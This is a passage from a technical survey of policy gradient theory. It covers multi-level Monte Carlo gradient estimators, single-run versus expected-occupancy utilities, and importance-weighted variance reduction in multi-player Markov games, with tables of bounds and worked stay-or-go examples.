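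A bias of order 1/√M is expensive, because a bias below ε requires ε^−2 runs at every update. Ganesh and Aggarwal trace the ε^−4 total of earlier policy gradient methods for these objectives to this requirement. They reduce it to ε^−2, the best possible order for ordinary rewards, in two ways. If the derivative is smooth, about 1/ε updates with 1/ε runs each are enough. Otherwise, they use a multi-level Monte Carlo estimator, which works as follows:

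1. Draw a level Q, which equals k with probability 2^−k.
2. If 2^Q is at most a limit B, play 2^Q runs. Otherwise play one run.
3. Let D_m be the derivative computed from the average of the first m runs. Return D_1 + 2^Q · (D_(2^Q) − D_(2^(Q−1))), or just D_1 if 2^Q exceeds B.

The factor 2^Q cancels the probability of the level, so in expectation the estimator equals D_1 + (D_2 − D_1) + (D_4 − D_2) + …, where everything cancels except the last term, D_B. The estimator has the same bias as an estimate from B runs, but it uses only about log₂ B runs on average, because level k uses 2^k runs and is drawn with probability 2^−k. In stay-or-go with B = 1,024, it uses ten runs on average and has a bias of 0.00015 in the pseudo-reward difference, compared with 0.016 for a plain average of ten runs.

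The method increases the variance, here to roughly 8 from 0.08, so a single estimate is much worse than the plain average. It helps only when the learner takes many small steps, because the noise then cancels while a bias would not. Ganesh and Aggarwal use a step size of about ε and about ε^−2 updates.

Their guarantees also require every return to stay above some positive constant, since the fairness utilities are not smooth otherwise. The policy class must be rich enough, and its scores varied enough, for the natural policy gradient to reach the optimum. In a game, all players would have to draw the same level Q, because they must keep their policies fixed until the extra runs end.

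### What the proofs for games allow for

The table compares the published bounds, omitting constants that depend on the utility. M is the number of runs per estimate, and the last column gives the number of runs per update used in the convergence proof.

| Source | Setting | Bias | Variance | Runs per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalogiannis and colleagues | Two opposed players | Included in the next column, apart from truncation | 1/((1−γ)^6 · α² · M) | ε^−4 and ε^−8 for the two players |
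| Barakat and colleagues, simulator | Potential game | γ^H, if M is at least of order γ^(−2H) | Included in the bias bound | ε^−2 |
| Barakat and colleagues, own trajectories | Potential game | γ^H | n²/((1−γ)^4 · α · M) | ε^−3 |
| Ganesh and Aggarwal, plain average | One learner, smooth derivative | 1/((1−γ)^4 · M) | 1/((1−γ)^6 · M) | ε^−1 |
| Ganesh and Aggarwal, multi-level | One learner | 1/((1−γ)^3 · √B) | log B/(1−γ)^6 | log(1/ε) |

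Ganesh and Aggarwal's variance bounds cover only the error in the estimated derivative. They exclude the ordinary noise of a policy gradient. For a linear utility, for example, their bound would be zero even though that noise remains.

In *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games*, Kalogiannis and colleagues bound the mean squared distance between the estimate and the gradient for truncated play, a distance that includes the plug-in bias. Elsewhere they describe the gradient estimates of the player with the penalised objective as unbiased, which is not true in general when that player estimates its own pseudo-reward. This error is probably harmless, because a batch of ε^−8 runs makes the bias tiny.

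That batch is a large part of why the method needs so many trajectories. The method makes order ε^−5.5 updates, nearly all of them by the player in the inner loop, so it needs about ε^−13.5 trajectories in total. The proof sets this player's exploration rate α to order ε³, and its variance bound contains 1/α² because the proof assumes every score has its largest possible length. If separate runs were used to estimate the occupancy and the gradient, averaging over the actions would give 1/α instead, and the batch would shrink to order ε^−5.

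Kalogiannis and colleagues also find that far fewer updates, of order log(1/ε), are enough if both players' utilities are strongly concave, meaning that they curve downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The final policies then converge in expectation. The curvature provides the inward pull that matching pennies lacks. When the utilities are merely concave, an occupancy penalty has to provide it. In a repeated game of rock-paper-scissors with a useless fourth action, a heavier penalty made learning faster but left the players further from equilibrium.

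For potential games with a simulator, Barakat and colleagues choose the number of runs M so that the sampling error is no larger than the truncation error γ^H. At γ = 0.9, each extra step of play lowers the truncation error by 10% and raises the number of runs required by 23%. Without a simulator, their bias bound contains only γ^H, omitting the plug-in error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that error is at most of order 1/√(αM), the same order as the noise the proof already allows for, so the ε^−5 total still holds.

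Wolf and colleagues consider one learner who explores under a constraint, and they add the quadratic penalty with weight β. They estimate the occupancy, the size of the violation and the gradient from the same batch of runs. This takes fewer runs than separate batches would, but it makes the three estimates dependent, which is a further source of bias. The penalty multiplies estimation errors by β, so the batch size must grow like β²/ε². Keeping the violation below ε requires β of order 1/ε, so the method needs on the order of ε^−4 runs per update and ε^−6 in total.

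The authors expect the true requirement to be lower, and their experiments support this. In a small grid world with a safety limit, their method kept the violation below 0.01 at 92% of the checkpoints from the last 1,000 training epochs. A method that adjusts the penalty weight during training did so at only 51%, because its policies kept oscillating around the limit. Setting β too high mainly slowed learning and hardly changed the final entropy.

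### The expected run or the actual run

So far the utility has applied to the expected occupancy, which is an average over many runs. This suits a company that operates a thousand robots and wants them to cover a region together, but a single drone with one battery needs good coverage in the one run it makes.

The average utility of single runs equals the utility of the expected occupancy when the utility is linear, and is never higher when the utility is concave. For example, entropy is concave, and in stay-or-go at p = q = 0.5 the entropy of a single run's occupancy averages 0.530, while the entropy of the expected occupancy is 0.617.

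The gap between the entropy of the expected occupancy and the average entropy of a run can be much larger. Suppose the players toss a shared coin before play, and both stay forever with probability 0.444 and otherwise both go immediately. The expected shares of s and g are 0.5 each, so the entropy of the expected occupancy is at its maximum, 0.693. But in every run the players spend either all their time in s or 90% of it in g, so the average entropy of a run is 0.18.

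The best policies differ too. If player 2 keeps q = 0.5, the best stationary reply is p = 0.22 for the expected occupancy and about 0.33 for a single run. Even the best stationary joint policy reaches an average entropy of only about 0.55 per run, because the number of steps in s remains random. If both players count steps, staying for six and then going, every run has an entropy of 0.692. In general, the best action depends on the occupancy accumulated so far in the run, so a stationary policy is not enough. Adding this occupancy to the state gives a problem with ordinary rewards again, but the number of possible occupancies can grow exponentially with the length of play.

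The single-run objective, by contrast, is easy to estimate without bias. A player can use REINFORCE with the run's utility in place of its total reward, and needs no plug-in derivative. But the player cannot use reward-to-go, because the utility does not split into contributions from separate steps.

This also explains the last row of the table of gradient estimates. If player 1 estimates both the occupancy and a REINFORCE gradient from the same run, the run's total pseudo-reward is its entropy minus 1. Subtracting 1 does not change the gradient estimate on average, so the estimate centres on −0.169, the gradient of the average single-run entropy. Player 1 would unintentionally maximise the single-run objective and settle near p = 0.33 instead of 0.22.

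Work on the single-run objective is still mostly about planning. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* is named for the difference between the two objectives. Ganesh and Aggarwal point to a 2025 method for maximising the expected utility of a run's returns. Peng, Tian and Fain, who developed it, guarantee its approximation quality and running time, but the method plans with a model of the environment, and they do not bound the number of samples needed to learn from play.

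## Reusing earlier trajectories to reduce variance

A plain policy gradient method uses each trajectory for one update and then discards it. Consecutive policies usually differ only slightly, so a learner can correct its last gradient estimate for the new policy, which takes fewer new trajectories than estimating the gradient from scratch. For a single learner, this reduces the number of trajectories needed to about ε^−2, the best possible order. In a game, the correction depends on how every player's policy has changed, but an independent player sees only its own change.

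### Correcting an old estimate

Suppose a learner has just moved from parameters θ_k to θ_(k+1) and plays one trajectory τ with the new policy. The usual estimate g(τ; θ_(k+1)) is unbiased for the new gradient. The same trajectory also yields an unbiased estimate of the old gradient, if the learner multiplies g(τ; θ_k) by the importance weight

w(τ) = P(τ | θ_k) / P(τ | θ_(k+1)) = product over steps t of π_old(a_t | s_t) / π_new(a_t | s_t).

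As before, the transition and stopping probabilities cancel. Averaging w(τ) · g(τ; θ_k) over play under the new policy gives the sum over all τ of P(τ | θ_k) · g(τ; θ_k), which is the old gradient.

Recursive variance reduction keeps a running estimate u and updates it by

u_(k+1) = g(τ; θ_(k+1)) + (1−c) · [ u_k − w(τ) · g(τ; θ_k) ],

where c is a number between 0 and 1. At c = 1 the learner forgets the past. At c = 0 it adds the estimated change in the gradient to the old estimate. On average, each update shrinks the previous error by the factor 1−c and adds no new bias. It does add noise, but most of that noise comes from the difference between two estimates made on the same trajectory, which is small when the two policies are close.

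In stay-or-go with discount weights, a fresh REINFORCE estimate has variance 405. If player 1 moves p from 0.50 to 0.51 while player 2's policy stays fixed, the difference g − w·g has variance of about 1.1. Suppose player 1 raises p by 0.001 per update and plays one run each time. If these variances stay constant, the best c is about 0.005 and the variance of u settles near 2, about the same as averaging 200 fresh runs at every update. A plain running average with the same c would have a variance of about 1 but lag behind the falling gradient by about 2.3, more than half the gradient's size.

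### Weights without a limit

The weakness of this scheme is that the weight can have large or even infinite variance. Paczolay and colleagues give a one-step example in which the policy is a normal distribution with a fixed mean and an adjustable standard deviation. If the policy being evaluated has a standard deviation 20% larger than that of the policy that generated the trajectories, the weight has variance 0.11. At 40% the variance is 2.6, and from about 41.4% it is infinite. Most convergence proofs nevertheless assume that one finite bound on this variance holds for every pair of policies. *On the Global Optimum Convergence of Momentum-based Policy Gradient* (2021) notes that this assumption may fail in practice and mentions clipping the weights as a common remedy, though clipping biases the estimate.

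Long trajectories make this problem worse because the weight is a product of ratios, one for each step. Xu and colleagues shorten the products by multiplying each reward only by the ratios up to its own step. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Variance Reduction Based Experience Replay for Policy Optimization*, remove the long products by reusing single steps instead of whole trajectories. However, reusing older steps can add more bias while lowering the variance.

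Defensive importance sampling, a technique that Paczolay and colleagues brought to policy gradients, changes how the learner plays. It draws each new trajectory from the new policy with probability ½ and from the old one otherwise. The weight for either policy is then

P(τ | θ) / ( ½ P(τ | θ_k) + ½ P(τ | θ_(k+1)) ),

which can never exceed 2. A bounded weight alone is not enough for the proof, which also needs the difference between the two weighted estimates to shrink as the policies approach each other. Paczolay and colleagues prove this too: the mean squared difference is at most a constant times the squared distance between the policies. The constant grows like 1/(1−γ)^5.

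Cesani and colleagues combine these parts in one algorithm:

1. Estimate the first gradient from a large batch of N trajectories.
2. Take a projected gradient step with the current estimate u.
3. With a small refresh probability, play N new trajectories under the new policy and replace u with their average reward-to-go estimate.
4. Otherwise, play a small batch of B trajectories, each from the new or the old policy with equal probability. Compute weighted gradient estimates for both policies from this batch, and apply the recursive update.
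5. Return to step 2.

With c = 0, this is a defensive version of the earlier method PAGE-PG. With no refreshes, it is a defensive version of STORM-PG, which relies on c alone to reduce the effect of old errors.

### From ε^−4 to ε^−2 for one learner

Early work compared methods by the number of trajectories they need to find a stationary point, here a policy whose gradient has length at most ε. REINFORCE needs on the order of ε^−4. In 2018 Matteo Papini and co-authors introduced SVRPG, the first variance-reduced method. Their analysis gave the same rate as REINFORCE, but a later one improved it to ε^−10/3. Xu and colleagues then reached ε^−3 with a recursive estimator, though the exponents in their paper are half as large because they bound the squared length of the gradient. STORM-PG and PAGE-PG matched ε^−3 with simpler schedules. All these variance-reduced methods assumed that the variance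 of the importance weights is bounded. Paczolay and colleagues removed that assumption and kept the ε^−3 rate.

The exponents follow from counting updates. A plain method with one trajectory per update needs a step size η of order ε² to keep noise from overwhelming a gradient of length ε. Each update then increases the objective J by about ηε², so covering the whole range of J takes order ε^−4 updates. With the recursive estimate, c must be of order ε² to suppress the fresh noise, but η can be of order ε because the noise in the differences shrinks along with the steps. The larger step size reduces the number of updates to order ε^−3.

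Paczolay and colleagues also prove that these two rates are the best possible in a simplified model, where the learner sees rewards and scores but not states or actions. The rate is ε^−4 if each query gives an estimate for one policy, and ε^−3 if it gives linked estimates for two. The bounds do not cover ordinary play, in which the learner also sees states and actions, but they show that the gain comes from evaluating two policies on the same randomness.

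A stationary point need not be a good policy. To bound the distance from the best value J*, Cesani and colleagues assume weak gradient domination:

J* − J(θ) ≤ χ · (length of the projected gradient at θ) + ψ.

The constant ψ allows for local optima up to ψ below J*. A policy whose return is r + ψ below J* has a gradient of norm at least r/χ, so it improves quickly while r is large. Halving r takes order 1/(ηr) updates. The last halving dominates the total, so reaching r = ε takes order 1/(ηε) updates instead of 1/(ηε²). The number of trajectories needed falls to order ε^−3 for the plain method and ε^−2 for the recursive one.

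Others had come close. A method called N-PG-IGT, which uses no weights, needs ε^−2.5, and two methods reach ε^−2 by also estimating second derivatives or the geometry of the policy space. Cesani and colleagues get ε^−2 up to logarithms from gradients alone. The bound is of order

χ³ R² / ((1−γ)^4 ε²),

with R the largest reward, and it holds for the final policy rather than for an average over updates.

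The assumptions limit how far this result applies to deterministic policies. The hidden constants include the largest score length, which is of order A/α under direct parameterisation with exploration rate α. If α must shrink along with ε, the proven bound therefore gains further powers of 1/ε. Cesani and colleagues also verify weak gradient domination for policies in which every change of parameters noticeably changes the action probabilities. A nearly deterministic softmax policy does not meet this condition.

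The matching lower bound uses two almost identical problems. In each, one state gives a reward of R per step until play falls into a second state that gives none. One of two actions keeps play in the rewarding state with probability p + δ instead of p, and the problems differ only in which action that is. For a learner that favours the wrong action to lose at least 4ε, δ must be proportional to ε. Telling apart two probabilities that differ by δ takes order 1/δ² observations, and hence order ε^−2 trajectories. The smoothness of the objective does not help, because the uncertainty is in the transitions. The constant is so small that at γ = 0.9, R = 1 and ε = 0.01 the bound requires only about four trajectories, so the useful part of the bound is its exponent. The upper and lower bounds also differ by a factor of the effective horizon squared.

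### Experiments with one learner

Cesani and colleagues tested the algorithm on a pole-balancing task and three simulated robots, with five runs per setting. The table gives the average return over the training budget, with standard errors.

| Task | Reward-to-go | Recursive, momentum only | Recursive, refreshes only | N-PG-IGT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 396 ± 35 | 482 ± 8 | 417 ± 38 | 380 ± 39 |
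| Swimmer | 24 ± 6 | 41 ± 8 | 26 ± 5 | 26 ± 1 |
| HalfCheetah | 13 ± 30 | 106 ± 52 | 24 ± 33 | 88 ± 23 |
| Hopper | 202 ± 22 | 370 ± 90 | 234 ± 28 | 369 ± 24 |

The momentum version beat the plain reward-to-go estimator on every task, but its lead over N-PG-IGT on the last two tasks is much smaller than the noise.

The settings that worked also don't fit the theory well. The proof calls for c close to zero, so the learner keeps nearly all of its past estimate. On CartPole, c = 0.9 did best, c = 0.5 learned much more slowly, and c = 0.1 never solved the task. At c = 0.9 the update keeps only a tenth of the correction, so the estimate comes mostly from new trajectories. Similarly, the version with refreshes did better when it refreshed more often. Part of the gain may come from more frequent updates, since the momentum version updates after every 5 to 16 trajectories, while the full batches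 hold 50 to 256. Cesani and colleagues report lower gradient variability for the momentum version, but they measured the spread of individual trajectories' contributions, not the error of the recursive estimate.

### The weight of a joint trajectory

In a Markov game the probability of a trajectory contains every player's action probabilities, so the importance weight is a product over all steps and all players. Suppose that at each step each player's ratio of old to new probability has second moment 1.05. A player with two equally likely actions gets this figure by comparing that policy with one that picks an action 61% of the time. The weight of a run of L steps then has second moment m^L, where m = 1.05^n for n players. Under random stopping, averaging over L gives

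(1−γ) · m / (1 − γm), if γm is below 1,

and infinity otherwise. The table evaluates this at γ = 0.9. Its third column uses runs of exactly 66 steps instead. The last column gives the largest shift away from 50%, rounded down, that all players can make together before the weight's variance becomes infinite under random stopping.

| Players | Second moment, random stopping | Second moment, 66 steps | Largest shift |
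|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 25 | 0.158 |
| 2 | 14.2 | 630 | 0.113 |
| 3 | infinite | 16,000 | 0.092 |
| 10 | infinite | 10^14 | 0.051 |

Discount weights with step-wise ratios relax the condition to γ²m < 1, which four players still satisfy but five do not. Smaller policy steps also help, but the largest safe shift falls like 1/√n. *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (2026) proves the same kind of growth for cooperating agents. The second moment of the joint-ratio weight is at least a constant times the product of (1 + χ_j²) over the agents involved, where χ_j² is the variance of agent j's ratio.

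Defensive sampling would limit the variance. If all players toss one shared coin to choose between their old and new policies, the joint weight is at most 2 for any number of players. If each of the n players tosses a private coin, the bound rises to 2^n. Even with a shared coin, player i still needs the ratios of everyone else's action probabilities to compute the joint weight, and it knows only its own.

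A player that uses only its own ratio gets a biased estimate. Suppose both players in stay-or-go move from 0.50 to 0.51, so that player 1's true gradient falls from 4.26 to 4.11. With only its own ratio, player 1 estimates the old gradient as 4.23, because it evaluates its old policy against player 2's new one. It therefore estimates a fall of 0.12 instead of 0.15. This error is small for one update, but it accumulates through the recursion. If both players move by 0.001 per update and c is 0.005, the estimate ends up about 0.6 too high.

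In general, this bias is of order η/c times the gradient. To keep it small, a player must lower η to the order of c, which is ε². Ignoring exploration, the number of trajectories needed to reach a stationary point then returns to order ε^−4, no better than plain REINFORCE.

### Methods for several players

Players can recover the joint weight if each sends one number per trajectory, the logarithm of its own ratio. To keep their policies private, agents in *Multi-agent Off-policy Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Partially Observable Environments* (2024) repeatedly average these logarithms with their neighbours, then multiply by the number of agents and exponentiate. *Multi-Agent Off-Policy TD Learning* (2021) proves that the error of a ratio estimated through such exchanges shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds of communication.

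A compromise is to keep only the most important part of the ratio. *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Off-Policy Evaluation in Two-sided Markets* (2022) estimates a policy's value from old data on many interacting regions. The full ratio is too noisy, and a region's own ratio leaves out the influence of its neighbours, so the method uses a ratio that depends on the region and an average over its neighbours. This works to the extent that the average captures the neighbours' influence.

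Several methods extend the recursive update to multiple learners. In *Distributed Policy Gradient with Variance Reduction in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents mix their parameters over a network and track one another's gradients. *Decentralized Natural Policy Gradient with Variance Reduction for Collaborative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives each agent a trajectory generated under its own policy and a weight computed from that policy, and *DePAint* (2023) uses the same kind of weight for agents with safety constraints. This weight is exact only if changes in other agents' policies don't affect the trajectory, which is not the case in a Markov game.

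*On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) states a rate of ε^−4.5 episodes for independent players in Markov potential games, compared with the ε^−5 that *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* reaches without variance reduction. In the former, each player applies the momentum update to its own REINFORCE estimates. The method uses no large batches, so the players don't have to agree on when to freeze their policies and collect one.

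The proof has a gap because the update re-evaluates the old policy on the new trajectory without weighting, while the supporting lemma shows that an estimate is unbiased only for the policy that generated the trajectory. In stay-or-go, if player 1 alone moves from 0.50 to 0.51, its gradient falls by 0.12, but the unweighted correction lowers the estimate by 0.84 on average.

The exponent is doubtful as well. Momentum methods of this kind need order σL/ε³ trajectories, where σ² is the variance of one estimate and L² bounds the ratio of the mean squared difference between two estimates to the squared distance between their policies. Mao and colleagues bound σ² by order 1/α and L² by order 1/α³, with α of order ε, which gives ε^−5. Joint weights would repair both faults. They cancel the old policy's large score for a rare action, which lowers L² to order 1/α². A rough count then does give ε^−4.5,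 but only if the players share their ratios.

In simulations on a one-shot team game and two small Markov games, the method often found the best equilibrium and did better than independent Q-learning. The comparisons do not include the same method without momentum, so they do not show what the variance reduction contributed.

No variance-reduced policy gradient method appears to reach a Nash gap of ε with order ε^−2 samples from independent play. Even with perfect joint weights, the single-learner proof would not extend to potential games, because it assumes weak gradient domination, which fails for the potential. When both players in stay-or-go always stay, the gradient is zero but the value is 9 below the best, so the assumption holds only with ψ of at least 9. The gradient in a game bounds how much each player could gain by changing its policy alone, but not how much the potential can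 still rise, so the ε^−2 sample count no longer applies.

Turn-taking avoids most of these difficulties and already reaches a total of order ε^−3 in potential games. If only one player changes its policy at a time, the weight is just that player's own ratio, so the player could use the single-learner method, provided that the method's assumptions hold in every turn.

Nobody has shown that ε^−2 is unattainable, either. Mao and colleagues derive a lower bound of that order for potential games by giving all players but one a single action, which reduces the game to a single-learner problem. They expect the bound to be very loose, since it ignores the difficulties of learning among several players. They also show that independent players can attain ε^−2 for a weaker goal, a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal tells the players what to do and no player gains by deciding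 in advance to ignore it. Their algorithm learns state values instead of following policy gradients. It works in any finite-horizon Markov game, but the players need a common random seed to play the resulting policy.
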